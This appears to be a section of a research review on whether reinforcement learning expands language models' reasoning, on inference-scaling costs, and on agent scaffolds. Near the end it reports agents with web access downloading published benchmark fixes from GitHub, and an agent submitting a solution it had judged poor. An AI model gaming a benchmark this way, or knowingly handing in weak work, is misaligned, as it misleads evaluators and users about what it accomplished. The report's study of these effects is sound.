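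Rewarding only the answer can improve a model's reasoning if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose 30% of attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.34. Under GRPO's formula, attempts with correct reasoning have an average advantage of +1.18 and the others −0.51, so training favours correct reasoning even though the grader checks only the answer. This argument is equally compatible with reinforcement learning adding ability and with it bringing out what is there, because it assumes the model already reasons correctly some of the time.

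The result also depends on the model used to judge the solutions. There were too many to read, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-weight model check each one several times, and confirmed some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand. That model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so it may be more likely to overlook errors in reasoning written in the style that reinforcement learning produces.

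Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some solutions themselves. On grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess rarely passes a full set of tests. So lucky answers probably don't account for the whole pattern, though they do inflate the base models' AIME scores at very large k.

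### Longer training

The models in these comparisons might not have been trained for long enough. In May 2025, researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere published ProRL, a method meant to test this. It continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, with changes to GRPO that keep the model trying varied answers. One change is to periodically replace the earlier copy of the model used in the drift penalty, as DeepSeek did. The researchers argued that previous runs had covered one subject and ended before the model had really explored, and they reported new kinds of reasoning in their own trained model.

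Wu and colleagues tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. They counted the questions each model solved at least once instead of comparing averages. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388. The ProRL model alone solved 48, the starting model alone solved 175, and neither solved the remaining 793.

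The gain in reliability was much larger than the change in reach. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first version of ProRL raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but both it and the starting model reached 100% by 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it raised pass@1 from 4% to 28%, but at 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model scored 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead at every k tested. Of the 48 questions that only the second version solved, 39 were outside maths. This fits the suggestion that reinforcement learning extends a model's reach mainly in areas where earlier training left it weak.

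The experiment has two limitations. Its starting model, with 1.5 billion weights, had already learned from R1's solutions, so it was not a base model. Also, a question that a model solves about once in 10,000 attempts may be solved in one test and not in the next, so some gains and losses are due to chance. Chance can't explain the difference between 48 and 175, but it could explain why Phi4-Reason-Plus, a 14-billion-weight model, gained 16 questions and lost 23.

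Wu and colleagues also trained the same base model on one dataset in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning caused a net loss of solvable questions on four of six benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning caused no net loss on any. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher when given one attempt per question (41% to 36%), but the fine-tuned model scored higher when given 256 (67% to 55%).

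### Help with unsolved problems

Because a model gets no training signal from problems it never solves, one remedy is to give it a few solutions from outside. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they had the model attempt every training problem 256 times to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They then fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model and ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

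Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models. Plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, with changes on individual benchmarks ranging from −18 to +24 points. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved in total, and 226 of these became solvable. Since 350 problems were unsolved at the end, about 38 that the starting models had solved must have become unsolved.

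These gains can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because each model also received between 60 and 103 teacher solutions over the three rounds, and Cai and colleagues don't compare against a model that had the solutions but no reinforcement learning. The baselines are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge competition maths, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 17% within 256 attempts. Qwen3-8B also began at 0%, and reached 23% on AIME 2024 and 12% on AIME 2025. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of that model began at about 20% and reached about 68% on 120 AIME problems. The baselines may be low because the test cut off long answers, in which case some of the gain could come from learning to finish in time. Cai and colleagues also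 count 86 unsolved problems for another model, but their reported scores imply about 53.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that a few dozen well-chosen examples may be enough to get reinforcement learning started on problems where it would otherwise learn nothing.

### Similar gains from sampling or tiny updates

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, it should be possible to get the same improvement without training. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tried this with power sampling, which chooses answers in proportion to the base model's probability raised to a power α. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The program can't calculate this for every possible answer, so it repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep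 the change. Karan and Du report single-attempt results as good as those of reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

Later papers reduced the computation the method needs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports producing answers more than 10 times faster than the original method, and presents the results as strong support for the view that the reasoning is already in the base model. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) concentrate the rewriting where the model is uncertain, and reach 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

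But the equivalence seems to fail on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with reinforcement learning, limiting both to 8,192 tokens per answer. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling did no better overall than always taking the most likely next token. It also left more answers unfinished, so a higher token limit might help it somewhat.

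Another approach is to keep the training but let it change very few parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters (26 bytes) and brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning needed an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to match this, probably because it also trains the model to imitate the wording of its examples. By the test of information and compute set out earlier, such a small update means that skill at grade-school maths was largely latent in the model, provided that finding those 13 values took little compute. On harder benchmarks such as AIME, Morris and colleagues kept about 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth of the usual number of parameters, which is still a small update but much less extreme than 13 parameters.

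Park and colleagues took the attention heads that had emerged during GRPO and raised their activity by 30% in the model without GRPO training. Its MATH score rose from 56% to 60%. Halving the activity of the same heads raised the score to 63%, so the result is weak evidence on whether those heads are responsible for the skill.

### Which decisions change

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

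The trained model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. Imitating the trained model's other habits didn't work. A rule that inserted "Wait" at certain points cut the score to 4.5%, so the timing of the model's checks seems to matter. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the substitutions were ordinary words.

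These answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent is around 250 substitutions in each. A base model would almost never make the same 250 choices by luck, but it can still reach the right answer through many different texts. At k = 256, the base and trained models scored almost the same, at 61.6% and 61.4%.

The mixture of the two models solved 67.5%. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but not quite over the base model. The trained model used about 3 different openings in 16 answers, while the base model used nearly 16. Some of the trained model's lost reach therefore seems to come from repetition, and a developer might be able to keep the better decisions without losing the variety.

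### Whether one success in 256 attempts is an ability

Calling a 2% success rate an ability is reasonable in one sense. A model with random weights would practically never write a valid solution to a competition problem, so a base model that does so once in 50 attempts must have learned most of what the solution requires. Safety testers also have good reason to count it as an ability, since an attacker who can recognise a successful attempt can keep trying until one works.

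Solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts is of little use to most users. They need a way to find the correct answer among the 256, which is easy with a test suite but hard with a legal opinion. They also have to pay for the attempts, which would use 94 million tokens at Claude Opus 4.8's average token use per SWE-bench task. Some tasks, such as sending an email or changing a live database, allow only one attempt.

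The cut-off is also arbitrary. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution, but they defend the values they used as practical. A model that fails all 256 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence. It is better to report how far training raises the success rate, and from what level, than to say that an ability is present or absent.

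### Agent tasks

Most of this evidence comes from problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that reinforcement learning might do more for agents, which get new information from their environment after each action. Two papers from 2026 support this suggestion.

Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measure how success varies with the number of attempts (k) and the number of rounds of interaction allowed in each (T). For agents that use tools, the lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the base model grew as k increased, the opposite of the result in maths. Fine-tuning on matched data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve, so they conclude that the gain came from exploration rather than exposure to the data. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve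 in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that the trained agent stayed ahead of the base model as k grew.

A lead that grows with k means that the base model's success rate on some tasks is far below 1 in k. The agent may have learned a new strategy, or it may have become more reliable at steps it could already do. Greater reliability is enough to explain the lead on a long task where every step must succeed, for example if training raises the success rate of each step from 80% to 98%.

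| Steps in the task | Success before training | Success after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 10 | 11% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 36% |

The base model already succeeds at each step four times out of five, but it completes the 50-step task only about once in 70,000 attempts. Its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is under 0.4%. After training, the model completes the task more than a third of the time. Reinforcement learning has made it more reliable at steps it could already do, and this has brought the whole task within its reach.

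Training directly on the 50-step task would be hard, because only about one in 4,400 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. On 10-step tasks, 84% of groups would contain one, so a developer could train on short tasks and rely on the improvement carrying over to longer ones. Real tasks are easier than this example in some ways, because an agent can notice a mistake and go back, but harder in others, because an early misunderstanding can spoil every later step.

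The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. A base model may also fail at agent tasks because it doesn't write its commands in the format the scaffold expects. Training would fix that quickly and produce a large lead over the base model at every k, even if the model learned little about the task. Comparing the trained agent with a base model fine-tuned only enough to use the format would help show how much of the lead comes from learning the format.

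### From small open models to frontier training runs

Nearly all these experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and most of the training was short and limited to maths. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of the 5.3 million that DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated in training. Leading developers now train on many more kinds of task, often inside a scaffold. ProRL suggests that longer training alone doesn't reverse the pattern, at least in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but that result may not hold for a much larger model trained on far more varied problems.

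A stronger base model could make the measured gain from reinforcement learning larger or smaller. It solves more problems, so reinforcement learning has more correct answers to build on. But it also leaves fewer benchmark problems unsolved, so there is less room for a gain to appear. Among the larger models that Wu and colleagues tested, for example, Phi4-Reason-Plus and its starting model both solved 2,474 of 2,950 questions.

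For short maths and programming problems, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find. For long agent tasks, the same training could plausibly let a model complete whole tasks it couldn't complete before, because small improvements compound, and early results from agents suggest that it does. Testing this at the frontier would require running a leading base model and its finished version many times in the same scaffold, on problems newer than the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic could run that test, but outsiders can't while the base models' weights remain private.

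## Gains from longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model write longer answers, as it did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the extra inference compute, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, whether the token answers 2 + 2 or a competition problem. A model with 32 billion weights does about 64 billion operations per token. Most of these run in parallel. The number that can run in sequence, each using the previous one's result, depends on the model's fixed number of layers.

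Suppose a model has to say whether a string of a thousand 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, answering at once, can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and manageable size can solve. Mathematicians showed in the 1980s that the even-or-odd problem is not in this class, so such a model must fail on long enough strings. If the model first writes T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T logic gates can. Here it would write "even" or "odd" after each digit, switching at every 1, so each new word would depend only on the previous word and the next digit.

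The number of reasoning steps also matters. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain adds little capability if it grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but a lot if it grows in proportion to that length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the first chain would have about 10 steps and the second about 1,000.

These theorems describe what a model could compute with suitable weights. They don't guarantee that training will find those weights, and they don't rule out a deep model solving short problems without writing anything. Epoch AI notes that models' ability to reason without written steps seems to be growing exponentially, apparently not because of reinforcement learning. Some problems that now take many written steps may later take fewer.

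### Many attempts and one answer

A developer can use extra inference compute for one longer chain of thought or for many separate attempts. In a long chain, the model can build on earlier results and correct earlier mistakes, but the user has to wait longer. Separate attempts can run at the same time, but each one starts from scratch, and the system needs a way to choose among them.

If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the probability that at least one of 16 independent attempts is correct, called pass@16, is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. Whether the user gets a correct answer also depends on how the system picks one of the 16.

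| How the system picks an answer | Chance that the reply is correct |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 20% |
| A perfect check | 97% |
| A check that also passes 1 in 100 wrong answers | 94% |
| A check that also passes 1 in 10 wrong answers | 71% |
| Majority vote, all wrong answers different | 86% |
| Majority vote, one wrong answer appearing 30% of the time | 23% |

With the weaker check, the system picks at random among the answers that pass, and about 29% of those are wrong. More attempts would add wrong answers as well as right ones, so accuracy would never rise above about 71%.

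A majority vote needs no check, and it works if the model's wrong answers are scattered. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra votes make the result worse. In the last row of the table, the right answer wins 23% of the time with 16 votes, 11% with 64 and almost never with 1,000.

Repeated attempts helped o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, much more on math problems than on science questions. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of AIME 2024 math problems with one attempt each. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a majority vote over 64 attempts only raised the score from 77.3% to 78.0%. The score on the biology questions fell slightly, from 69.2% to 68.4%, although that could be noise.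 Presumably o1 tended to repeat the same mistake on the science questions it got wrong.

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 using the public tests, tests the model had written, and a learned score. It got 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 chosen at random. When the system instead submitted 10,000 programs per problem and left the selection to the contest's grader, it got 362 points, enough for a gold medal.

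### The o1 curves

OpenAI introduced o1 with two charts of its AIME accuracy, one showing accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other with the compute used per answer. Both plotted compute on a logarithmic axis without numbers. Epoch AI, following Ord, estimates that each chart covers roughly a 100-fold range of compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning and from about 20% to 80% with more compute per answer. Ord's 10,000-fold estimate for reinforcement learning starts from those two slopes.

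A nearly straight line on such a chart is little evidence of how the model uses the compute, because repeated attempts can produce a similar line. With a 1% success rate per attempt and a perfect check for correct answers, 10 attempts succeed 10% of the time, 30 attempts 26%, and 100 attempts 63%. With the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, this curve also looks fairly straight in the middle. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* concludes that the chart can't distinguish o1's reasoning from brute force, though its guess is that o1 did better. In o1's favour, the chart counts only the single answer o1 gave, so no outside check picked out a lucky attempt.

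### How much of the gain comes from length

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers by comparing a reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the model he assumed it was built from, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He took this assumption from earlier work by Ho and Berg at Epoch AI, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

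Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with different limits on its reasoning. Ord plotted each score against the number of tokens the model wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a line through the points. The older model fell slightly below the line. Its vertical distance from the line is the newer model's gain at equal length, which Ord calls the "RL boost". The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

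| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH the longest chains were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers, and on GPQA Diamond more than 10 times.

Ho and Berg credited training with about half the improvement, based on a comparison between the older model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched off. But even without reasoning, the newer model wrote about twice as much. On Ord's line for MATH, doubling the length adds nearly 6 points, about as much as the whole gain at equal length, so their method probably overstated the effect of training.

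The practice AIME figure depends heavily on the straight line, which can't continue below 0% or above 100%. Ord also tried S-shaped curves and still found that the gain at equal length was by far the smaller part. The older model may also not be the true starting point. If Anthropic made other improvements between the two models, some of the gain at equal length did not come from reinforcement learning, which would strengthen his conclusion. The larger weakness is that he compares only one pair of models, both from the same company and now old.

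Ord's percentages measure how much of the improvement the developer must keep paying for, not how much depended on training. He says that reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of the longer chains. An untrained model told to write 30 times as much would probably have repeated itself or lost track of its reasoning, and gained far less than 28 points. Training was therefore necessary for most of the improvement, including the part that Ord counts under length.

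### Longer reasoning and larger tasks

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research makes a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, which points out that a model may use more compute simply because it is doing a bigger job. It proposes comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge for the same work.

Redwood Research counts higher spending per job as inference scaling only when the model's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same work. If a person charges $60 an hour, a model that does a one-hour job for $5 and a successor that does a ten-hour job for $50 both cost 8% of the person's price, so the tenfold increase doesn't count. If the successor needed $400 for the ten-hour job, it would cost 67% of the person's price. That would count, and it would leave little room for another such increase. Redwood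 suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, since the curves Redwood uses to explain it are invented.

Ord accepts the same arithmetic in a separate essay on agents. If tasks get three times longer each year and costs also triple, the model's cost stays the same multiple of a human's. He worries that costs may be growing faster. The objection also does little to weaken his figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because both models worked on benchmark problems of the same size. It matters more for agent tasks, where newer models take on longer work.

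### Reasoning settings in 2026

Many developers now let customers choose how much a model reasons, but the gain from the highest setting can be small. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's best score was 13.1 points above that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that its score at medium reasoning was 11.4 points above. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI models on puzzles they have not seen before, also reports small gains. Going from high to maximum effort raised Claude Opus 5's score on the foundation's second set of puzzles from 88.3% to 90.4% and left its score on the easier first set at 97.5%.

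ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detailed figures, with scores and total costs at six settings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize used two harnesses. The standard one keeps only the notes the model chooses to write, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

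| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The score in the standard harness rises by 45 points from low effort to maximum, while the cost falls by almost a third. The cost probably falls because each move in a game costs money, and a model that thinks for longer before it moves may need fewer moves. A single maths question has no moves to save, so longer reasoning just costs more. It is less clear why the model did twice as well with reasoning set to "none" as it did with low effort. It may have compensated by writing out steps in its notes.

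In the other harness, effort barely changes the score, because every setting scores close to the maximum. The benchmark has little left to measure for the newest models. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November 2026.

### Paying once or at every use

Suppose a short answer costs 1 cent and an answer with 30 times as much reasoning costs 30 cents. If $10 million of extra training could produce the same improvement in short answers, it would pay for itself after about 34 million answers. A company with a popular product would reach that number quickly, so it should prefer to train. A customer with 100 hard questions would pay only $29 extra for the longer reasoning, far less than any training run would cost. Customers can also buy long reasoning only for the questions that need it.

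Ord is concerned about the first situation. He says that the large AI companies were already starting to use more compute to serve customers than to train models, so multiplying the cost of each answer by 10 or 100 hurts them, and gaining more customers can't fix that.

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts that the cost is real but argues that it is temporary, because the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell by only about a factor of 3, which is equivalent to a factor of about 5 over a full year.

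The cost is falling because newer chips do more computation per dollar, better software produces tokens more cheaply, and developers can train models to reason more concisely. They can also train a smaller model on a larger model's written reasoning, which replaces an expense on every answer with a training cost. Epoch AI estimates that, overall, the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the same range for knowledge, reasoning, maths and software benchmarks. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in about one and a half to two years.

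The range may be too optimistic for practical work. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on a larger model's outputs tend to be more brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but a reasoning model may use many more tokens on the same question, so the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an answer.

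Falling prices also help less with the newest abilities, since the best models keep moving to more expensive work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 59 on its index at $1.04 per task, while OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 at about a fifth of that cost. Total spending can rise even while each level of ability gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of programming agents, valued at public prices, was recently doubling about every month. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that such trends will probably make access to the leading models more expensive, while most people use smaller models that soon match today's best. A rival that reaches today's level a year late would then pay much less per answer than the leader does now.

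## How scaffolding turns a model into an agent

A model can't open a file or run a test by itself, however long it reasons, so the scaffold has to do that.

### The agent loop

Most scaffolds use some version of a loop that researchers call ReAct. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a simple one for programming tasks, which works like this:

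1. The scaffold puts together the model's input: standing instructions, a description of each tool, the task, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a request to search the repository for a function's name.
3. The scaffold checks that the agent has permission to do this, then carries it out.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the record. If the action failed, it adds the error message so that the model can try something else.
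5. The loop repeats until the model submits its work or the run reaches a limit, which in this case was 300 steps.

The model's weights don't change during the loop, and the model stores nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send the whole record of the task so far with every call. The instructions and tool descriptions alone can be long. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured them at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, and 800 in the very simple mini-SWE-agent.

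Suppose these take up 7,000 tokens and each step adds another 1,000. After 50 steps the record is 57,000 tokens long, but the model has processed nearly 1.6 million tokens of input. Providers charge less for text the model has just processed. One provider in Liu and Han's study charges 29% of the normal price for it, and another charges 3%.

### Tools and planning

In 2024, giving a model the right tools made a large difference. SWE-agent, the scaffold that raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench from 1.3% to 12.5%, had a file viewer and an editor designed for a language model. Its developers later released mini-SWE-agent, which has neither and instead lets the model type commands into bash, a standard command line, as a programmer would.

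Fan and colleagues tested how much a richer set of tools still helps. Their full scaffold had separate tools for reading, editing and searching files. It also prompted the model to write a plan at the start and showed it the current plan on every later turn. They removed one part at a time and ran four models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Full scaffold | Bash instead of the tools | No written plan |
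| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3, 30 billion weights | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Nemotron-3, 120 billion | 44.0% | 42.4% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-3, 550 billion | 65.8% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, 128 billion | 68.6% | 45.4% | 69.0% |

The smallest model needed the tools. When it had only bash, it kept calling tools that weren't there, apparently because it had learned those calls in training. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 66% of its runs ended that way. The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with bash alone, at about half the cost, since it could combine several operations in one command. But size doesn't explain everything. Mistral's model was strong overall but lost 23 points without the tools, and a third of its runs ended before it edited any file.

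Planning raised only the smallest model's score. Without a plan, 69% of that model's runs ended before it edited a file, compared with 28% with one. For the largest Nemotron model and Mistral's model, planning barely changed the score but cut the cost by about 30%, mainly because the models repeated fewer checks after editing.

### Memory and summaries

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Once the record no longer fits, the scaffold has to shorten it or end the run.

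The fullest version of Fan and colleagues' scaffold does this in two stages. When the record passes 60% of the usable window, the scaffold replaces the long outputs of old tool calls with short placeholders. If the record still passes 85%, the model summarizes the oldest events. The instructions, the task and the most recent turns stay unchanged.

With a window of 32,000 tokens, this raised the largest Nemotron model's score from 6.4% to 55.6%. Averaged over the four models and several ways of shortening the record, the gain was 36 points with a 32,000-token window and 3 points with a 128,000-token window. Most of the gain came from runs that would otherwise have overflowed the window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a similar effect with a window of about 20,000 tokens. Shortening old results and intervening when the agent stalled raised the number of solved tasks from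 43 to 72 out of 169. Leading models have much larger windows, but a long enough task will fill those too.

Summaries lose detail, and an agent that summarises its summaries loses more each time. In long debugging sessions, Codex's repeated summaries used to drop details such as why an earlier fix failed, according to *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」発表 Codexのコーディングは前世代からどれだけ進化？*, from the Japanese technology site @IT. With the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI let Codex keep detailed notes from one context window to the next and search the old windows.

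Fan and colleagues tried something similar by storing the removed outputs and letting the models retrieve them. The models rarely did, and their scores didn't improve. But the tasks were fairly short, and nobody had trained the models to use the retrieval tool.

### Reliability over many steps

Small error rates compound over a long task. If all 20 steps of a task must succeed, and each does so 95% of the time, the agent completes the task with probability

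0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose the scaffold checks every step, catches 80% of the errors and lets the agent retry once. A step then succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the check catches it and the retry is right:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

0.988²⁰ ≈ 0.79

A fairly modest check therefore more than doubles the success rate. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

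| Check and retry | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 95.0% | 36% |
| Catches 80% of errors, one retry | 98.8% | 79% |
| Catches 80%, unlimited retries | 99.0% | 81% |
| Catches 95%, one retry | 99.5% | 91% |
| Catches 80%, one retry, but also rejects 10% of correct steps | 98.3% | 71% |
| Catches 80%, one retry that works only half the time | 97.0% | 54% |

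Improving the check helps much more than allowing unlimited retries, which adds only 2 points because most of the remaining failures come from errors that the check misses.

In all but the last row, a retry counts as a fresh attempt with the usual 95% chance of success. Real retries often have a lower chance, because an agent that has misunderstood the bug report will probably misunderstand it again. If it writes its own test, the test may contain the same misunderstanding. A check works best when it uses information from outside the model, such as an error message or a test that someone else wrote.

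The calculation also assumes that steps are equally likely to succeed on every task. Suppose steps succeed 99% of the time on half the tasks and 91% on the other half. The average is still 95%, but the agent completes 82% of the easier tasks and 15% of the harder ones, or 48% overall. The simple formula's 36% is therefore too low overall and much too high for the harder tasks.

Real failures do cluster this way. Liu and Han reran the same agents, with nothing changed, on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Typically, only 13% of outcomes switched between pass and fail. Several models solved about half of these tasks, so if each attempt had been a coin toss, about half of their outcomes would have switched. An agent that fails a task once will therefore probably fail it again, and plain retries help less than the formula suggests.

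*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that tested their code after their last edit had roughly double the odds of solving the task, with the scaffold, programming language and length of run held constant. Some of this may be reverse causation, since an agent that is lost may never have anything worth testing. The typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one, so most failing agents kept working rather than giving up early.

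Scaffolds can limit this waste. Fan and colleagues' scaffold sends a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. But an agent may recognise a mistake and still not fix it. In one run that METR examined, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

### Several agents

Some scaffolds divide the work among several copies of a model. In METR's Triframe scaffold, one copy suggests a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. Claude Code has one main agent that can start others to search the code or plan the next steps. One of these agents can read 20 files and return one paragraph, which saves space in the main agent's context window.

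The evidence that this improves results is weak. In METR's comparison, Claude Code beat the plain ReAct loop in 50.7% of resampled results, about what we would expect if the two scaffolds were equally good. Early measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Copies of one model probably share many misunderstandings, so a group of them may be less reliable than its size suggests.

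### One model in different scaffolds

The best test of a scaffold is to change only the scaffold and keep the model and tasks the same. Liu and Han did this with seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs without changing anything, which most earlier comparisons had not done.

Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as running the agent again, while switching models changed the outcome of 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the scaffolds Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, although Claude Code sends the model about 20 times as much fixed text.

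There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. So a developer can't assume the best scaffold for one model will be best for another.

Cost differences were larger and also depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5.

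Dan and colleagues got similar results with three open models on 642 tasks. Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than 2 points across three scaffolds, while scores for a third model, Inkling, varied by 7.5. The task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share is low partly because all three models solved most of the tasks.

Both experiments cut off the agents' internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the published fix from GitHub. If only one scaffold in a comparison had a browser, researchers could mistake the effect of such downloads for better engineering.

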